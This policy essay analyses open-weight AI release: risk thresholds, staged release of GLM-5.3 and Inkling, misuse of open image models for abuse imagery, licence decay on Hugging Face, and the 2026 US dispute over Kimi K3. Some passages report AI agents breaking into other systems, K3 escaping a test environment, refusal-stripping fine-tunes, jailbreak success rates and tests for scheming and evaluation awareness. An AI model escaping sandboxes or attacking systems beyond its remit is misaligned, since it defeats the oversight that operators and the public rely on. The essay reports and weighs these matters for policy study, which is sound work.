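A model crosses the threshold when its environment, its potential abusers and its abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. The assessment then puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs further safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and a developer should suspend the release of a red one.

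Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 tasks that involve turning known flaws into working attacks (the numbers in this example are invented). It judges that the harm would be unacceptable if anyone could freely use a tool that completes 50 of them, so it sets its red line at 50 tasks.

| | Offered as a closed service | Published as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer's servers, with filters and logs | Any computer, with no monitoring |
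| Threat source | Customers who get past the account checks | Anyone, including groups that can retrain the model |
| Enabling capability | 12 tasks before the safeguards step in | 40 tasks as released, 55 after retraining |
| Societal resilience | The developer can block an abuser while defenders make repairs | Defenders can run the model too, but nobody can block an abuser |
| Zone | Green | Red |

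Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open-weight models because the same weights that are acceptable behind the service are unacceptable in public. In the example, retraining adds 15 tasks, so a skilled attacker could bring a model at 35 up to the original red line of 50. A developer that has tested only the unmodified model should therefore treat 35 as its limit. A developer that has tested a retrained copy should compare that copy's result with 50, since comparing it with 35 would count the retraining twice, but should still leave some margin for better tools.

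The zone can also change without any change to the model. If software companies learned to repair flaws within days instead of months, the developer might move its red line to 60, and the retrained model would then be yellow. This is sensible in principle, but it also gives an easy argument to a developer eager to publish its model, because society's resilience is the hardest of the four factors to measure. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. METR had criticised OpenAI for relying on a holistic process with undisclosed thresholds, and the same criticism applies here. Developers could at least publish the figures behind a claim of resilience, such as how long operators take to install a security repair.

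Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, one of their measures for models in the yellow zone. They reserve full publication for the green zone, so a yellow model's weights can become public only if the developer finds that the risk is lower than it feared, makes the model safer, or concludes that defences have improved enough. Any of these could have happened in the two weeks after the announcement, but the model card does not show which one did. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its release, the only measures left in the framework are those taken by others, such as hosting platforms and defenders.

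### What staging can and cannot do

Staged release is useful because what a developer learns at one stage can lead it to cancel the next. If the developer will publish the weights whatever the testers report, the stages only delay the release. Z.ai made publication depend on finishing its assessments, but it also announced a date before they were complete. After that, customers expected the weights, and cancelling would have been embarrassing.

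Seeing little abuse during a monitored stage is also weak evidence that there will be little after the weights are released. A criminal who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks has no reason to try an attack on a service that keeps logs. Vetted testers who attack the model, and retrain it if allowed, give better evidence.

Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, a repair is available, and half of those still exposed install it every 30 days. About 7,200 are still exposed after two weeks, and 625 after four months, which is the lower end of AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models. On these assumptions, two extra weeks help defenders much less than that lag does, provided somebody uses the closed models to find the flaws. A delay of several months would help more, but it would also keep the model from defenders who can't get anything comparable.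 Z.ai gave this as its reason for openness, arguing that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

Thinking Machines Lab, the American company founded by Mira Murati, proposed a form of staged release that need not end with public weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which it published two weeks before Z.ai's announcement, recommends that developers choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. Defenders would get early access through a service and could later fine-tune the model. Vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public would have monitored access before the developer decided whether to release the weights. If the evidence did not support more openness, the model would stay at its current stage, perhaps until defences improved.

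Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is the most useful of these stages, and Thinking Machines sells this service. A hospital or bank can adapt the model to its own data and get many of the benefits of openness, while the developer can still see what customers do and end their access. Customers give up privacy and have no guarantee that the model will remain available. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so this stage is riskier than ordinary API access.

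Thinking Machines had not followed all of these stages with its own first model, Inkling. It put the full weights on Hugging Face at the launch in July, before it published the proposal, although four outside organisations had already tested the model. The company also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and concluded that they gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models provide. Its post does not include the scores. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

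Inkling was not among the most capable models, so immediate release was easier to justify than it would have been for GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines concedes it has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready. A regulator could require developers to answer those questions before the first stage begins, when they don't yet know which answers would let them publish.

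Official Chinese guidance deals more with what developers and open-source communities owe users. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. This may help a company that wants to use a downloaded model safely, but it will not stop an attacker.

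China's government has also encouraged open release. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that its support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, but they saw no guarantee that it would continue. If officials decided that some models were too dangerous to publish, that decision could affect the worldwide supply of open models more than the voluntary framework does.

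### Does openness make loss of control worse?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they lack evidence that openness makes it worse. They still adopt red lines for loss of control from an earlier framework that covers all advanced models. A model that resisted human control could therefore fail the assessment, but the threshold would be no lower for an open model than for a closed one.

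The best-known incidents so far support their view. OpenAI was running its own models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, as was Meta in the Muse Spark incident, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on it. But developers of closed models have had the most capable agents and test them intensively, so it is not surprising that they had the first incidents. These cases are weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of strangers ran equally capable agents.

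Openness may also matter before any such incident occurs. A developer can shut down a dangerous closed model but not every copy of an open one. An agent that tried to copy itself to other machines would have to steal the weights of a closed model but could download those of an open one. And people who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes can weaken its safety training by accident, as Tse and colleagues themselves point out. This might make some agents harder to control.

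Hardware limits this danger for now. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so running a copy takes powerful machines, which somebody has to pay for and can switch off. The limit will weaken as computing gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

Some developers and officials already take the possibility seriously. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise when it was being evaluated, and used the results in its decision to publish. According to a September 2026 headline in the newsletter AI Safety in China, China's AI regulator has flagged loss-of-control risks.

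The lack of evidence for loss of control is a good reason not to ban open models over that risk, but the assessment before release should still cover it. Testers could retrain a copy of the model until its safety training is gone, then check whether it evades monitoring or tries to spread.

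## Open image generators and the control of copies after release

Open image models have a longer record than open models that can hack as well as GLM-5.3, which are too new to show what happens to published weights over several years. In 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. People have since used it and its successors for advertising, animation and design. Some have also used open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse.

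This harm is grave for the people depicted, but it is not catastrophic in the sense used here, because no single use of an image model kills dozens of people or shuts down a power grid. It consists of many separate offences, so a measure that prevents only some of them is still worth having.

### The evidence on misuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic abuse, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The total rose by 14 per cent, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) shows that reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491. The two measures can diverge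 because one report may contain many images.

These figures are probably too low. Euronews explains that analysts label an item as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says so, which means they may miss convincing fakes. The foundation also cannot see what people make and keep on their own computers or share over encrypted networks.

The counts do not show which models people used. But the foundation's analysts, who monitor offenders' forums, report that offenders still prefer open models because they run locally and no company moderates the results. Some offenders avoid commercial services for fear that the company could identify them. Monitoring a closed service therefore deters some people, though it may only send them to an open model.

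Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied models that produce pictures of identifiable people. On a platform that specialises in image models, they collected every model variant that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439 variants, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

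The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular variants on that platform and on Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so they could not measure how many variants produce sexual pictures. A download might lead to thousands of images or none. The study also missed anything people share privately. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops closed image models, but the counts come from public data that others can check.

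### Safer versions and older copies

Stability AI filtered sexually explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. But Hawkins and colleagues report that the unfiltered version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 LoRAs, small add-on files that change what an image model produces. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Four per cent were for version 1.5 and 2 per cent for versions 2 and 3 together, while 69 per cent were for a newer family of models from another developer. The survey covered add-ons of every kind, so these shares may reflect picture quality more than any wish to avoid a filter. Still, a developer that publishes a safer version has to compete with its own earlier release and with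 other developers' models.

Filtering also protects image models less well than it protected the Deep Ignorance models, which lacked specialised knowledge of biology. A filtered image model can still generate images of people, and a little fine-tuning can restore much of what the filter removed. The record of image models is therefore weak evidence against filtering biology data, though it strongly supports filtering before a developer's first release.

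### How licence terms get lost

Stable Diffusion's first licence prohibited certain harmful uses. Such terms are now fairly common. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) examined almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face and found that 12.1 per cent used a "responsible AI" licence, which restricts how a model may be used, and 61.5 per cent used an open-source licence.

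People who alter a model and publish the result often leave these terms out. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models of all types on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and one derived from it. They began with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of copying and alteration. They used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions. Tested on 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, the program found 91 per cent of the restrictive ones, and 96 per cent of the licences it flagged were restrictive.

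The share of descendants that still stated a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, that share is about 35 per cent after two steps, 20 per cent after three and 7 per cent after five.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms apply to a model. An outsider cannot tell if the model has no clear licence information, and it is doubtful that they can if one of its ancestors has none. The terms could be determined for only 38 per cent of direct descendants. That share rose to around half at some of the next steps, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because beyond it an outsider cannot determine the terms for at least 80 per cent of models. The result for the first step probably matters more, since most derivatives are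 only a few steps from the original.

Licence terms last better in ordinary software than in derived models. Among packages written in the Python programming language, restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 within two steps, on a scale where 1.00 is the strictest licence, and then roughly levelled off. A software package lists the other packages it needs in a form that programs can read. A derived model's licence carries over from its parent only if somebody copies it, although the parent's abilities carry over automatically.

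Hosting platforms could fix some of this. In simulations, one rule made models with missing licence terms inherit their parents' terms. It did not move the horizon when platforms enforced it for fewer than half of those models, because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Another rule required every publisher to declare a licence, with restrictions as the default. At 75 per cent enforcement, it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, although individual runs ranged from eight to more than 30.

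The study covers one platform at one time, and it measures what publishers state, not what the law requires. A restriction may still bind someone who has never seen it. But a company that wants to obey the terms has to know them, and many will not. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for machine learning, including those that prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2 per cent of the steps from a model to an application.

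Licence terms may not prevent misuse even if every copy of a model keeps them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of language models, explains that its developers chose a standard open-source licence without restrictions because people who intend misuse may ignore the terms, while responsible users bear the burden of interpreting them. This is largely right about criminals, but restrictions have some value to platforms because they give them a reason to remove a file. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a singing model based on China's leader, Xi Jinping, on the grounds that the licence of one of its components ruled out political uses. The example also shows that a platform can use such terms against satire.

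### Hosting platforms and payment companies

Hawkins and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the variants they examined on the specialist platform depicted real people, compared with 4 per cent on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. The specialist platform prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by advertising the model with an innocent picture. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the sites also attract different users, and the researchers selected variants from each slightly differently. Almost 200 variants depicting real people were still available on Hugging Face in December 2024, apparently because the site mostly waited for complaints.

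The specialist platform did much better at enforcing another rule, its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no model meant to produce them. The platform said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month.

In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models for making abuse material on a single dark web forum. Some of them imitated known victims of abuse. Removing a model from a mainstream platform stops people who would have come across it by chance or who lack the contacts to get it elsewhere, but it does not delete copies that people have already saved. The files are small, work offline and are easy to share.

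Platforms could also act against the people who upload most. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, nearly 3 per cent of the total. Banning the busiest accounts would help, but it would leave many other uploaders, since half of the 2,804 had shared only one variant.

Payment companies can pressure a platform by threatening to stop processing its payments. A platform that depends on subscriptions or sales could change its rules in response, but the threat would have little effect on the people who make the models. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that the makers of the celebrity variants had received a total of about $1,500 in tips, or roughly one cent for every hundred downloads, so they were evidently not doing it for the tips. Payment companies have more influence over people who sell abuse images, but the foundation quotes one seller who accepted only cryptocurrency, which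 card companies do not control.

### Making possession a crime

Most laws in this area punish people for making, having or sharing illegal images. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill would also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a model for generating child sexual abuse images. In March 2026 the bill was in the House of Lords, and the foundation expected it to become law within weeks. EU negotiators were discussing a similar offence. The United States had no federal law explicitly banning such generators, and one district court had ruled that the constitution may protect private possession of AI-made abuse images.

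Unlike any duty on the developer, a ban on possession applies to private copies. Police still have to find a suspect's computer, but if they search it for another reason and find the model, they can bring a charge without proving what the suspect made with it.

Judging by South Korea, such laws are likely to affect mainly teenagers. In 2024 people there shared thousands of sexual deepfakes of pupils, students and soldiers, and the government responded by making it a crime to possess or view such images. According to the foundation, more than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. Many teenagers would probably stop if they knew they could go to prison, so the threat of punishment may work better against them than against committed offenders.

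Lawmakers could not simply extend the ban on possession to language models. An image model altered to produce abuse images has no legitimate use, except perhaps for investigators, while a capable language model has thousands of lawful uses. An offence would have to cover only copies that someone has deliberately altered to cause harm, and that would be harder to establish in court for a model that writes code than for one built to generate images of an abused child.

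### Marks on pictures and on weights

Developers can build a watermark into an image model's output, a hidden pattern that identifies a picture as AI-made. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to mark it. A watermark helps newspapers and honest users, but it is less useful against someone with the weights, who may be able to remove it, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. Platforms also compare uploads with databases of known abuse images, but Africa and colleagues note that this method cannot detect newly generated images.

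Marks on the weights could show where a model came from and which terms apply to it. Xu and colleagues suggest signatures inside the weights, cryptographic records of each licence, and registries run by the platforms. They call all three immature. Such marks would mainly help companies that want to comply, because offenders have no reason to preserve them.

Africa and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, tried to identify what an add-on does even when its publisher conceals it. Descriptions are unreliable because a publisher can write anything, and only 21 per cent of the add-ons in their survey came with detailed training records. Testing a suspicious add-on by generating pictures may be illegal. Their program instead calculates the main direction in which the add-on changes the base model and compares that direction with examples.

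The researchers could not lawfully train abusive models, so they tested the program on harmless ones. It had to tell whether 300 add-ons trained on ordinary synthetic faces depicted children, youths or adults. Given two add-ons from different groups, it ranked them correctly about 99 per cent of the time on average. This is promising, but recognising age is different from recognising abuse, and the accuracy may not carry over.

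Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms, because harmful uploads are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads are harmful, and a test catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The platform would get 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The test would still be worth using, because staff could review about 1,100 flagged files much more easily than all 100,000. But it would not affect people who never upload their files to a platform that runs it.

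### Many offenders or a single attacker

Nearly all these measures make misuse harder, more expensive or riskier, but not impossible. If they stop 90 of 100 people who would each have made abusive images, the number of victims may fall by up to 90 per cent. For an attack that could kill thousands, the chance that at least one person succeeds matters more than the share who are stopped. The table assumes, for illustration, that each person's chance of success is independent of the others'.

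| Each person's chance of success | Chance of at least one attack if 100 people try | If 10 people try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 1 per cent |

Friction can be useful even against catastrophic risks when success is unlikely, because it then reduces the danger almost in proportion to the number of people it stops. When success is likely, stopping 90 people still leaves the danger very high.

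But friction mostly stops people who give up easily, and they were the least likely to carry out a complicated attack. If only ten of the 100 had any chance of success, and those ten are the most determined, removing the model from mainstream sites might not reduce the danger at all. A government that relies on platform removal therefore needs to know who is likely to get the model anyway, as well as how many downloads it has prevented.

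Companies that rent out computers could help control the largest language models after release. An offender can run an image model on a home computer, but many users of a language model as large as GLM-5.3 would have to rent machines. The rental companies could refuse to run versions that somebody has altered for harmful purposes, if they can recognise those versions.

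## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced a language model called Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, American officials tested the model, accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened sanctions. They couldn't block the release, because Moonshot didn't need their permission and was giving the weights away.

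K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.3. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, called it the largest open-weight model so far. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Lawfare, though Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the most powerful closed models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 outranked Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 in one comparison of text models, while costing roughly 40 per cent less.

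### Eleven days in July

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (20 July 2026) reported that parts of the administration were again looking for ways to keep Chinese open models out of American companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at their models. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had since left. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times report, also lists a 2026 option to ban American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers.

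The same week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training K3 on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible in such cases. But the administration also defended open weights in general, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains, and it accepted ordinary distillation, which many developers use to make small, cheap models. It objected to covert copying on an industrial scale, so its complaint was about how Moonshot had made K3, not what people might do with it.

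On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), twenty-five companies signed at first, and by 2 August there were 235.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. The files took up 1.56 terabytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering the model through a single marketplace that day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter the same day. After the industry's protests, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive, according to The New York Times.

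### A test four days before release

On 23 July the British and American institutes that had tested GLM-5.2, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and on the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact percentages.

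| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access and told it to attack. As in the GLM-5.2 tests, the network had no active defenders.

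K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network. As in CAISI's earlier comparisons, the American models ran without their outer safeguards.

The preliminary evaluation covered only cybersecurity, and K3's overall rating came from a single benchmark because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench, so a difference of a few points means little. The gap between K3 and the closed models is far too large to be explained this way.

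The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than it was in general. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put little effort into security training. K3's modest score stopped being reassuring about open models in general three weeks later, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose score had risen to 54 per cent through security training.

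K3 also escaped from a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers cited by MacCarthy, though it didn't break into anybody else's systems.

### What the companies wanted

The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose banning open weights because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed providers would be single points of failure. If most hospitals relied on one closed model, a fault in it could affect all of them at once.

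The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for fraud or bad code, since the authorities can learn from the first cases and prevent later ones. It's a poor rule for pandemics, because the first case might kill millions of people.

In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and wrote that his company had never advocated banning them. He argued that banning Chinese models in American businesses would do nothing to prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought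 the opposite at least as likely.

Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. An American law could forbid an American developer from releasing it. For a Chinese developer, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes applying the same tests to all models and making access to the American market depend on passing them. This would give Moonshot a reason to comply only if it cares enough about American customers. Amodei recognised that tests would have to be global to work, and he hoped that China would cooperate on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would harm it too.

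All of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Start-ups that build on open models avoid the fees for closed ones. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed a little later. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights, but it gives no details.

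Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its income comes from closed models, and controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition. This may fairly describe some lobbying, but Amodei's argument about bans goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, since a ban on Chinese models would have brought it customers.

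### Risks to the people who use a Chinese model

The case for restricting Chinese models is mostly about risks to the companies that build on them and to those companies' customers. A company that builds on K3 or Alibaba's Qwen might get insecure code, political bias or a hidden instruction that activates later, and it might come to depend on a supplier under Beijing's authority. Misuse is a different danger because an attacker can use the model to threaten people who may never have used it.

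The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects the evidence on the first kind of risk. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the American government. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals), compared with 8 per cent for American models.

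These results justify checking a model before using it for anything sensitive, but they are weaker evidence for a rule based on a model's country of origin or whether its weights are open. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking as well as or better than every DeepSeek model in the same study, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. The Manhattan Institute found no public evidence that the Chinese state had planted a backdoor in a model, but added that nobody can reliably verify that a model has none.

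Two congressional committees compared Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE in a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and replacing it later cost taxpayers a great deal. The comparison is fair in showing that depending on a supplier can be expensive, but it's less apt for security. A telephone network needs its supplier's repairs and updates for years, while a company can run a downloaded model on a machine with no connection to China. Switching to another model is also usually easier than replacing thousands of antennas.

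The Manhattan Institute proposes competing with Chinese models instead of banning them. The large American developers want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, developers that accept this "safe harbor" would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would address a real reason businesses choose Chinese models, which is that American releases are too irregular to plan around.

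But American models would have to be good enough to replace the Chinese ones and still safe to publish, and the institute admits that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow. A fixed schedule would also put developers under the same pressure that Z.ai created for itself by announcing a release date before finishing its tests. A sensible version would let a developer miss a date without losing its legal protection if the evaluation went badly.

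### The framework of August and the advice of 2024

On 4 August, White House officials told American developers that the administration's new testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. An executive order in June had called for the programme, in which companies voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August that the framework explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release.

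The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on cooperation that a Chinese developer has no reason to offer. He was right about Moonshot, but the exemption also covers American companies. MacCarthy points out that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although the closed version 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test. A developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, so it makes little sense to examine such a model less closely before release.

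The government can still test open models under the exemption, as CAISI had already done with K3. But it loses access to what only the developer knows and the chance to give advice while the developer can still act on it.

The exemption partly follows older advice. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It thought the evidence justified neither restrictions nor a promise never to impose them. It advised the government to collect evidence about models' abilities, risks and benefits, compare this evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became large enough. It also warned that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

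Two years later, the government was collecting better evidence. The joint evaluation appeared within a week of K3's announcement, and open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking had shrunk to between four and seven months. The NTIA would presumably have considered it relevant that a downloadable model can complete a simulated network attack. But the government had published no thresholds for open models, so nobody outside it could say whether K3's 32 per cent on ExploitBench, or GLM-5.3's 54 per cent, was a reason to act.

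Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a statute, but it doesn't rule out having an agency set thresholds and revise them every few months. Bessent had proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a large say over safety reviews. This regulator could revise thresholds quickly, though the companies might prefer high ones.

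### What changed by December

An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 20 November the House committees recommended extending the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. They also called for a national programme to support American open models and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, for the removal of Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

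The administration was considering a milder rule for private companies. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. As of that November report, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. But pressure was having some effect even without a law. The coding company Cursor, which had built a model on an earlier version of Kimi, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

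Members of Congress had proposed several bills:

- The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).
- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of April 2026 would have the government identify companies that improperly distil American models and consider sanctions, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains.
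- A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

None of the three, as described, would require a developer to test a model for catastrophic risk before publishing it. The Democrats won both houses in November, and some of them want stricter federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. The new Congress would meet in January.

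Congress was also considering tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, though by May it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, none of which had yet shipped.

### Whom each measure reaches

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on a hostile group that has the weights |
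|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal systems and contracts | Agencies and contractors | None |
| Duty to disclose use of Chinese models | Companies that care about their reputation | None |
| Sanctions or Entity List | Moonshot and American companies that deal with it | None, unless it relies on an American host |
| Ban on hosting models that fail a safety test | Hosting platforms and cloud companies within reach | Must use its own machines or a foreign host |
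| Mandatory tests before release | American developers, and foreign ones that want American customers | None, but defenders know what to expect |
| Chip controls | Sellers of chips and computing | None for this model; may delay later ones |
| Safe harbour for open releases | American developers that accept the terms | None; it may gain another model |

The measures aimed at Chinese models mostly affect law-abiding users, many of which are small companies. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy an American ban because a ban would most hurt companies that cannot afford the large American developers' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The firm signed the open letter, so it has an interest in the figure.

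Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what companies may export to it, but wouldn't forbid anybody to download K3, which Moonshot has already published. However, K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If such a company could no longer deal with Moonshot, it would have to stop offering K3 commercially, while a hospital that ran its own copy might carry on as before.

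A ban on hosting dangerous models, which MacCarthy supports, would affect more of the people who matter for catastrophic risk than a ban on Chinese models would. It would also apply to dangerous American models and would not restrict harmless Chinese ones.

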